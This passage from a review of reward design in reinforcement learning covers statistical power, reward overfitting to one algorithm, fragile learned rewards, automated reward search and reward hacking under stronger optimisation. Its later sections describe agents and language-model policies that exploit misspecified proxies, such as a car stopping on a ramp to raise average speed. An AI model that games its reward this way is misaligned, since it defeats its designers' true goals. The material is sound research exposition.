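| FourRooms | not within 10 million | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| Memory | not within 10 million | not within 10 million | 1,221 |

DreamerV3 is an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined experience. The coding agent could read where the reward was instead of finding it by chance. Its advantage shrank on tasks that require precise continuous movement. On a simulated two-legged walker, it needed about 530,000 steps to reach a target that PPO reached in 633,000. The method also requires source code, which exists for a simulator but not for a factory floor or a market.

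In robotics, designers do add many terms to the reward, often more than 20 for walking humanoid robots, according to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. They trained two real robot models to walk with fewer than ten terms, including rewards for matching the commanded speed and staying upright, and penalties for unusual poses and jerky movements. So at least some of the complexity is unnecessary, but even their simpler reward combines several terms rather than using a single task metric.

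Whether these terms change the optimal policy depends on their form. Potential-based shaping adds hints without changing the optimal policy, so the argument does not apply to it. However, Gupta and colleagues observe that designers rarely use it and mostly rely on hand-made terms that may introduce bias. Many terms are not hints at all. Seo and colleagues penalise jerky movements because they want the robot to move smoothly, and a term that could not change the optimal policy would be useless for that. Even a term that can change the optimal policy does so only if it outweighs the action gap in at least one state.

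When such a term does change behaviour, the task metric may not show it. Lee and colleagues wanted a humanoid to push a package to a target while keeping contact with it. The robot trained with rewards from Eureka, which uses a language model to write reward code, threw the package to the target instead, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

### How little a few runs reveal

The formula for comparing two actions also applies to comparing two reward functions, with training runs in place of trials. Here σ is the variation in final performance between seeds. With n runs per reward, the smallest difference one can reliably detect is about 4σ/√n:

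| Runs per reward | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3σ |
| 5 | 1.8σ |
| 10 | 1.3σ |
| 64 | 0.5σ |

If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, five runs per reward can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The smallest detectable differences for three and five runs are actually somewhat larger than calculated, because so few runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

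*NASDAQ* (2026), which presents a learning algorithm, shows how uncertain an average over a few runs can be. In the Atari game Freeway, its agent averaged 13 points over five seeds, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 25. An older agent, SPR, averaged 21, with an interval from 10 to 30. Five runs are too few to tell which agent plays this game better. Researchers comparing algorithms can average over 26 games, but a designer tuning a reward has only one task to measure.

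Testing ten reward terms by removing one at a time means training with 11 reward functions, which takes 704 runs at 64 runs each. A better plan is to switch every term on or off in a balanced pattern, so that each run provides information about all ten. About 128 runs then measure every term's average effect as precisely as before, provided that the terms act independently. They often don't. For example, a penalty on movement may matter only when the reward for speed is low.

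Automated reward design has the same problem on a larger scale. For each tabletop task, Lee and colleagues' system trains policies on four candidate rewards in each of five rounds, for a total of a billion steps. On two harder tasks, increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised the average success rate from 20 to 100 percent, so a wider search clearly helps. But picking the best of several noisy results also makes the chosen reward look better than it is. If eight rewards are equally good and each gets one run, the best result will on average lie 1.4σ above the mean.

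### Cheap simulation

Fast simulators are the strongest evidence against the claim that designers can do only a few training runs. Seo and colleagues trained a walking policy in 15 minutes on one graphics card by simulating thousands of robots in parallel. At that speed, 64 runs on each of two rewards take 32 hours. Seo and colleagues also point out that using fewer reward terms makes it practical to test many settings.

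Harder tasks take longer to train. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid in simulation to walk on real flat ground, which took about 20 minutes with their algorithm and 3 hours with PPO. Training it to climb real stairs took about 4 hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. On a single card, comparing two rewards on the stairs task with 64 runs each would take about 21 days with FlashSAC and 107 days with PPO. Kim and colleagues expect simulation to require more computation as researchers move on to tasks with complicated physical contact.

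Physical experiments can't run faster than real time. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which describes a platform for training agents on real hardware, cuts the usual Atari budget of 200 million frames to 10 million because the full budget is impractical. At the normal 60 frames per second, 200 million frames take 39 days and 10 million take two. Even with the smaller budget, 64 runs on each of two rewards would take more than eight months if run one after another. A trader can't rerun the market, and may need years of data to tell a small edge from luck.

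### Current sample-efficient algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the data needed for each run. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) improved a method that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating sequences of actions in it. Errors in the model can make a poor plan look good, so EfficientTDMPC averages its predictions over four versions of the model and several planning depths. On 42 simulated robot tasks, it matched the final performance of its predecessor, BMPC, with 57 percent fewer steps and about the same training time per step. The experiments mostly used four seeds per task.

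Using 57 percent less data per run allows 2.3 times as many runs with the same total data. Because precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs, this reduces the smallest detectable difference between two rewards by about a third. Halving that difference would require using 75 percent less data per run.

The near-human Atari score that Feigenbaum and colleagues achieved with two hours of play also has limited relevance to sparse rewards, because the benchmark's 26 games exclude those that require advanced exploration or memory. Averaging five learners reduces the errors in their value estimates, but it cannot provide information about a reward that none of them has found.

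A faster algorithm may also need a different reward. *FastTD3* (2025) reports that PPO and the faster FastTD3 algorithm learned notably different gaits from the same reward function. The researchers added stronger penalties to get a smooth gait from FastTD3, but with those penalties PPO trained slowly and learned to walk slowly.

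## Rewards tuned by trial and error to one algorithm

Designers usually find a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the reward until the agent performs well. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward function this way. All eight self-driving car research teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had also used trial and error.

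Each trial uses a particular algorithm with particular settings, so the designer may end up with a reward that suits the algorithm more than the task. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. A reward is overfit if it scores better than an alternative on the task metric with one algorithm and its settings, but worse across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. Suppose reward A leads to 90 percent success with PPO and 30 percent with DQN, while reward B leads to 80 percent and 70 percent. A designer who tests only PPO will choose A.

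Overfitting can also distort comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune a reward while their algorithm includes a new component, removing the component may lower performance even if it is no real improvement. The reward may just suit the algorithm they tuned it with.

### The Hungry Thirsty experiments

Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves between them. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger in a 200-step episode.

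A reward function in this experiment consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers took values between −1 and 1 and removed reward functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates.

Deep reinforcement learning was too slow to test so many rewards, so for PPO, A2C and DDQN (a version of DQN that reduces its overestimation of Q-values), the researchers used 107 rewards that experts had written by hand. All 107 made the right policy optimal in at least the easier layouts. For each reward, the researchers trained ten agents with each of these algorithms and ten with Q-learning, each for 5,000 episodes.

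They then ranked the rewards by task score under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings order every pair of rewards the same way, −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Settings compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
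| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A reward's performance with DDQN is therefore almost useless for predicting its performance with A2C. The most extreme case was a reward of −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. It scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, where the score is the number of steps without hunger during training, out of a possible million. The A2C agents may have learned to stay at the water, where they could collect 0.2 on most steps.

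The researchers picked this reward because its two scores differed so much, and selecting on that basis tends to exaggerate a difference. When they ran each algorithm 30 more times, the average scores were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference and too large to be due to chance.

Chance may also explain some of the low correlations. Each score is an average over only ten agents, so if many rewards work about equally well, luck largely decides their order. Ranking the same rewards twice with the same algorithm and fresh seeds would show how much luck matters, but the paper's main results don't include this check. Comparisons between discount factors are also harder to interpret, because changing the discount factor can change a reward's optimal policy as well as how an agent learns.

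Another test is less open to these doubts about noise. The researchers compared the best reward for one Q-learning setting with the top three rewards from another, testing each in the first setting with 1,000 runs. The first setting's own best reward was significantly better in 16 of 18 such comparisons. The best reward also differed in five of the six possible pairs of the four algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the task metric itself as the reward.

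### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to solve the same task. Participants had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The ten with the best agents earned a bonus. The first 12 participants used a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

The researchers calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy achieved the best possible task score. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. Only 14 also passed when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants, or 53 percent, had written a reward that failed in at least one layout.

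This happened mainly because participants judged how good each state was and ignored how rewards add up. One participant ranked the states from best to worst as neither hungry nor thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and both, and gave them rewards of 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the values look sensible as grades for each state.

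Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, as in the hardest 4 × 4 layout. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 on most steps. If it goes to eat instead, it gets 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, provided it doesn't become thirsty. It can then eat for about ten steps, earning 10, before it becomes thirsty and has to walk back at −1 per step. The whole trip gives 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step.

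Although 83 percent of participants graded states in this way, only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. Ninety-seven percent of participants added hints to the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

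To measure overfitting, the researchers looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. They trained new agents on all of these participants' rewards using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), an earlier reward beat the final one by more than 20,000 with at least one algorithm.

One participant's earlier reward function scored 138,092 with DDQN, while their final one scored 1,031. The final values were −5, 15, 5 and 100. These are close to the earlier values of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 when divided by 100, so the larger scale was probably the main reason for the drop.

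The 68 percent figure is weaker evidence than the 53 percent figure, which comes from calculated optimal policies and doesn't depend on noisy training runs. A margin of 20,000 is only four extra steps without hunger per episode, and with about four rewards per participant and three algorithms, there were many chances to exceed it by luck. The researchers also didn't test the final rewards with the participants' own algorithms and settings, so they didn't show that participants had traded general performance for better results with those.

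Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to specify the task and another to help the algorithm learn, treating the second as a setting of the algorithm. Researchers can then give each algorithm the training reward that suits it and judge all of them by the same task metric.

They also see their results as support for inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for environments the designer did not foresee. The method treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment, not as a complete statement of the goal. The agent infers which true objectives could explain the written reward and acts cautiously where those objectives differ.

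### Evidence beyond the gridworld

The controlled evidence for overfitting comes from a single gridworld, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. Its rewards consist of four numbers and ignore the agent's location, which leaves little room for hints. A robot's reward with 20 terms offers many more ways to overfit. But the gridworld task may be unusually sensitive, because a small reward for being hungry but not thirsty can keep an agent at the water.

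Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found a more moderate dependence in simulated control tasks. They trained PPO to land a spacecraft, varying one reward weight and one algorithm setting at a time over a 100 × 100 grid, with ten seeds per combination. The best weight for distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, while the best weight for tilting was nearly always close to zero. Some ranges of weights worked badly whatever the setting, which near-zero correlations alone would not suggest.

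They also ran automated searches over the reward weights, the algorithm's settings, or both, with the same computing budget. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk as far as possible, the median results were:

| What the search tuned | PPO | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward weights | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Algorithm settings | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

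Tuning both the reward and the algorithm worked best here, but on easier tasks it was often no better than tuning only one. For a four-legged robot trained with PPO, tuning only the algorithm gave 8,111 and tuning both gave 8,049.

Reward overfitting could be measured directly by comparing algorithms' scores under the best reward for each algorithm with their scores under the best single reward for all of them. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) makes a similar comparison for hyperparameters, between an algorithm's average score with the best settings for each environment and its score with the best single choice of settings for all environments. A larger gap means the algorithm depends more on tuning. In 4.3 million training runs, the PPO variants that raised the tuned score also widened this gap.

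### Learned rewards that fail to train new agents

A reward can also fail when a new agent learns from scratch, even with the same algorithm used to develop the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that a neural network learns from preferences. An agent produces short clips of behaviour, a labeller picks the better clip in each pair, and the network learns to give that clip a higher total reward. The agent then trains on this reward and produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by how well the agent trained alongside it performs.

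McKinney and colleagues instead froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it. In HalfCheetah, they gave the first agent between 1 million and 8 million steps of training, but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. With more training, the first agent did better on the true reward, but the new agents did worse.

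This is probably because a well-trained first agent mostly produces clips of good behaviour. The network then learns little about the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with, so its rewards for that behaviour may be misleading. The first agent avoided this problem because the reward developed alongside it.

The researchers could see such errors directly in a gridworld with two rooms. The first agents mostly stayed in the room that gave rewards, and the networks sometimes assigned high rewards to places in the other room. New agents trained on a single network's reward often ended with a true return near zero. When the researchers averaged the rewards of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the corresponding first agent.

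In another small gridworld, however, a larger training budget for the first agent did not harm new agents. Testing only in that gridworld would have missed the failure in HalfCheetah. McKinney and colleagues caution that their remedies may not work on larger problems either.

### Automated reward design

Automated systems can test far more rewards than a person can, and they do not have to grade states one by one. But if a system keeps whichever reward trains the best policy, it still selects rewards that suit the algorithm used in the search.

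The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues explicitly assumes a fixed learning algorithm. It divides a written instruction into subtasks, writes several rewards and trains a policy on each. A model that interprets images then uses videos of the policies to score each subtask and describe what went wrong, and the system uses this feedback to revise the best reward. Eureka, an older system, receives only numerical feedback, such as the success rate and the average of each reward term.

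Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. On 12 tabletop tasks, the average rating was 95 percent for their system, 87 percent for Eureka and 68 percent for the benchmark's hand-written rewards. On four humanoid tasks, the averages were 70, 47 and 25 percent. Eureka completed slightly more of the humanoid tasks but often in the wrong way. The ratings may be too favourable, because GPT-5 guided the search and related models may overlook the same faults.

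All policies in this comparison were trained with soft actor-critic. The search picked rewards that worked well with that algorithm, while the hand-written rewards came with the benchmarks. Part of the searched rewards' advantage could therefore come from overfitting to soft actor-critic. Training policies with a different algorithm on both sets of rewards would show how much.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also keeps the algorithm fixed within each benchmark when it compares six automated methods. It uses a modest version of PPO for some benchmarks because a stronger algorithm solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. Better algorithms may thus make the choice of reward less important on easy tasks, and a ranking of rewards found with a weak algorithm may not hold for a strong one.

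On ten robot-arm tasks, five rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward in EPIC distance. This distance also had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the score of the policy trained on each reward. Both results would be expected if the search were fitting rewards to PPO, but a reward quite different from the benchmark's can also describe the task well.

The methods themselves may be overfit to the tasks their inventors tested them on. Of 30 design choices, many from published methods, only four clearly helped across nine tasks. A policy could also score highly while behaving harmfully. One that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

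Rewards found by search can also depend on lucky seeds. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average reward function its system writes fails, so finding a good one takes several runs.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, measured the effect of lucky seeds by registering the tests in advance and retraining the best rewards with fresh seeds. The rewards gave bonuses for seeing a new view, picking up or dropping an object, and opening or closing a door. Two search methods tuned the bonuses, using PPO on two gridworld tasks. One was CMA-ES, which concentrates its guesses around the rewards that have done best so far, and the other was random search. The score is the average success rate over training:

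| Search method | Scores during the search, top three rewards | Scores with fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

Metoyer suggests that CMA-ES favoured rewards with lucky seeds. This can't be the whole explanation, because random search also picked its top three rewards by their scores on a few seeds, and those scores rose.

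The reward chosen from the CMA-ES search helped on a task that the search had not used. Training with it worked better than training PPO with only the task's own reward, but solved the task in just 4 of 20 runs. Training with an earlier hand-designed reward, which included bonuses specific to that task, solved it in all 20.

The same reward failed when Metoyer added an action, absent during the search, that gave the agent all remaining bonuses at once. On one of the original tasks, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the score of PPO without bonuses. Once an agent has used this action, it gets no further bonus for picking up the key or opening the door, so it probably lost the guidance that had helped it learn.

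The best reward can change during a single training run. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different reward and compares the copies' task scores. When the agent was unskilled, the ranking of rewards was unreliable or favoured a dense reward with many hints. Once the agent was more skilled, a reward closer to the task ranked higher.

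They used this to train a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet, starting with the dense reward and then switching. These are the average success scores over eight seeds:

| Training | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task-like reward throughout, with extra steps to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
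| Switch after a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training explains much of the improvement in the highest score but not in the final score. Results varied widely between seeds, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that switching is best in general. With rewards written by language models, the same short warm-up raised the highest score from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. Every method reached the maximum score on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task.

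Overfitting a reward to one algorithm does no harm if the designer needs only one policy and can check its behaviour. It matters when someone reuses the reward with a new algorithm or robot, or uses it to compare algorithms. Automating the search makes it easier to repeat in such cases. A search could also look for rewards that work more widely by testing each one with several algorithms and seeds, but this takes a lot of computation. A typical search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trains 40 policies, and using three algorithms with three seeds each would raise that to 360.

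## Small errors in the reward and stronger optimisation

An agent trained with a stronger algorithm on the same reward may earn more reward but do the task worse. This can happen when the reward is a misspecified proxy, meaning that it ranks some policies differently from the true reward, which would fully express what the designer wants. A stronger algorithm is more likely to find the policies that the proxy overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward.

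### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic study of reward hacking. They distinguished three kinds of misspecification:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little.
- **Wrong quantity.** The proxy uses a stand-in for what matters, such as average speed instead of commute time.
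- **Narrow scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

In "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (2022), Pan et al. wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling a few cars among human-like drivers, setting COVID restrictions, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each proxy, they trained policies with networks of different sizes and measured the true reward each policy earned. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

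| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
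| COVID | Ignores political cost | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Quantity | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Quantity | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights led to a lower true reward, compared with four of the other five, but nine hand-picked examples are too few to establish a pattern.

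The clearest case is a self-driving car that has to join a highway from a ramp. When the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the others didn't have to slow down. Suppose ten highway cars drive at 30 metres per second if the eleventh car waits, and all eleven drive at 25 if it merges. The average speed is 27.3 while the car is stopped, so stopping scores higher on the proxy. But over one kilometre, the average commute is 40 seconds if the car merges and about 61 seconds if it waits for five minutes first. The average commute keeps growing for as long as the car waits, while the average speed stays at 27.3.

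This sudden change came from a larger network rather than a different reward, unlike the policy switches described earlier. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it, because they all still merged.

In the COVID task, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. However, restrictions without visible signs of an outbreak are politically damaging, and the proxy did not include that damage.

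In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so treatment cost more. This counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues chose cost as the true reward, from the point of view of a patient who struggles to pay. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same kind of simulator with the roles roughly reversed, so that health was the true reward and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin.

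Four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, penalising shooting even helped, because agents that shot less and flew better survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level. The proxy that underweighted smooth movement was harmless for larger networks, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Whether a proxy is harmless can depend on how the agent becomes more capable.

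Most of the proxies, including most of the harmful ones, correlated positively with the true reward, so checking the correlation would not have been enough to identify the harmful ones. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Depending on the task and the measure, the detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 45 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

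### Average error and error everywhere

If a proxy is wrong by at most ε for every state and action, optimising it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true return, as shown earlier. A designer can usually measure only the average error on a dataset, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that gives two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time each and a third answer 2 percent of the time. The proxy correlates with the true quality of the answers but gives its highest score to the rare one. Suppose the scores are as follows:

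| | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives it | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

On the model's own answers, the proxy's average error is 0.024 and its correlation with the true reward is 0.80. Yet the best policy under the proxy always gives the exploit, which is the worst answer. If the error were at most 0.024 for every answer, the loss from choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward could not exceed 0.048.

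Training with a KL penalty shows what happens in between. A smaller penalty weight β means stronger optimisation:

| β | Share of exploits | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 1.20 | 0.001 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, and both the proxy reward and the true reward rise. Once few mediocre answers are left, the policy can increase the proxy reward further only by replacing good answers with exploits.

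Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a general limit. The gap between a policy's proxy return and its true return is at most

C × √(average squared error on the training data),

where C measures how far the policy has moved from that data. To compute C, divide the probability that the policy gives each answer by its probability in the data, square these ratios, average them over the data and take the square root. In the example, the square root of the average squared error is 0.17. A policy that always gives the exploit does so 50 times as often as the original model, which makes C about 7.1. The limit is therefore 7.1 × 0.17 = 1.2, exactly the gap between the exploit's two scores.

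*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a similar limit for the average absolute error and shows that some true rewards come arbitrarily close to it. These rewards concentrate the error on the answers that the policy has made most common relative to the data. If the policy gives an answer that never appears in the data, the average error does not cover that answer and there is no limit.

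*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each prompt's average from the scores before measuring the error, because an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt is harmless.

One remedy is to measure the reward's error on the outputs that training is likely to produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) labels outputs chosen to cover the range between the policy that the proxy favours and the one that the true reward would favour. This matters for language models because strong optimisation pushes them towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes.

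### Staying close to a known policy

Another remedy is to keep the agent near behaviour for which the proxy is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and measure the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards on the states and actions that it visits. They then prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward:

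improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both improvements are measured relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. In the example with three answers, the formula guarantees that the policy for β = 0.2 improves true reward by at least 0.11, and the actual improvement is 0.14. For β = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.48, and the actual loss is 0.43.

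Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on proxies for traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks based on those of Pan and colleagues. These are the median true rewards over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and insulin:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on different actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
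| Proxy, χ² penalty on different states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was far worse than not training. The χ² penalty prevented this in all three tasks, but in the pandemic task it achieved little of what training on the true reward could. The KL penalty compares only the actions, so it is too weak for the insulin task. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions, but over time takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

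These results come from the best of several penalty strengths. A designer who can't measure the true reward would find it harder to choose that strength.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the policy against the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. This improved the worst-case return in all their environments. But both guarantees apply only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits. Outside them, the correlation doesn't limit how low the true reward can be.

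### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on a proxy will first raise the true reward and then lower it, as in the table for β. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts, and training on it moves the policy in that direction. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise.

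Suppose the proxy's direction is 50 degrees from the true reward's. While the policy is inside the solid, it can move along the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises by cos 50° = 0.64 for each unit of distance. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face. If this path is 30 degrees from the proxy's direction and 80 degrees from the true reward's, the proxy rises by 0.87 per unit and the true reward by only 0.17. After another turn, the path may be 60 degrees from the proxy's direction and 110 degrees from the true reward's. The proxy still rises by 0.5 per unit, but the true reward falls by 0.34.

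Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues. A fall is less likely if the angle between the two rewards is small.

This also gives a rule for when to stop. If the designer knows that the true reward is at most θ degrees away from the proxy, training should stop once the proxy rises by less than sin θ per unit of distance. If θ is 50 degrees, the threshold is 0.77, so training continues along the first face, where the proxy rises by 0.87, and stops before the second, where it would rise by 0.5. The rule is cautious because it has to work for every true reward within 50 degrees of the proxy. If the true reward were 50 degrees from the proxy on the other side, it would be only 10 degrees from the direction of the second face, and stopping would forgo a rapid increase in the true reward.

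Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small grids, trees and random environments, using random rewards and an exact planning method instead of deep learning. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on the mix of environments and random rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies written by people would fail this way. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Estimating the visit counts for a deep network takes a lot of computation, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the designer assumed.

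The true reward doesn't have to follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of methods that optimise a model's answers without retraining it. In that analysis, the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimise by any method and to any degree. They call a proxy hackable if some policy does better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

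One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot simply decides which rooms to clean. Leaving out the kitchen can't reverse a ranking, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

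The two rewards disagree once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, has an expected value of 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen has a value of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward, so the proxy ranks it lower and the owner's reward ranks it higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If the agent can use any randomised policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from a useless proxy that gives every policy the same return. For policies that can choose a plan at random and stick to it, the argument has three steps:

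1. An unhackable proxy shares a best policy and a worst policy with the true reward. Choosing between these two at random, with suitable odds, gives any return in between.
2. For any other policy, find the odds that match its true return and the odds that match its proxy return.
3. If these odds differ, a mixture with odds halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the proxy is hackable.

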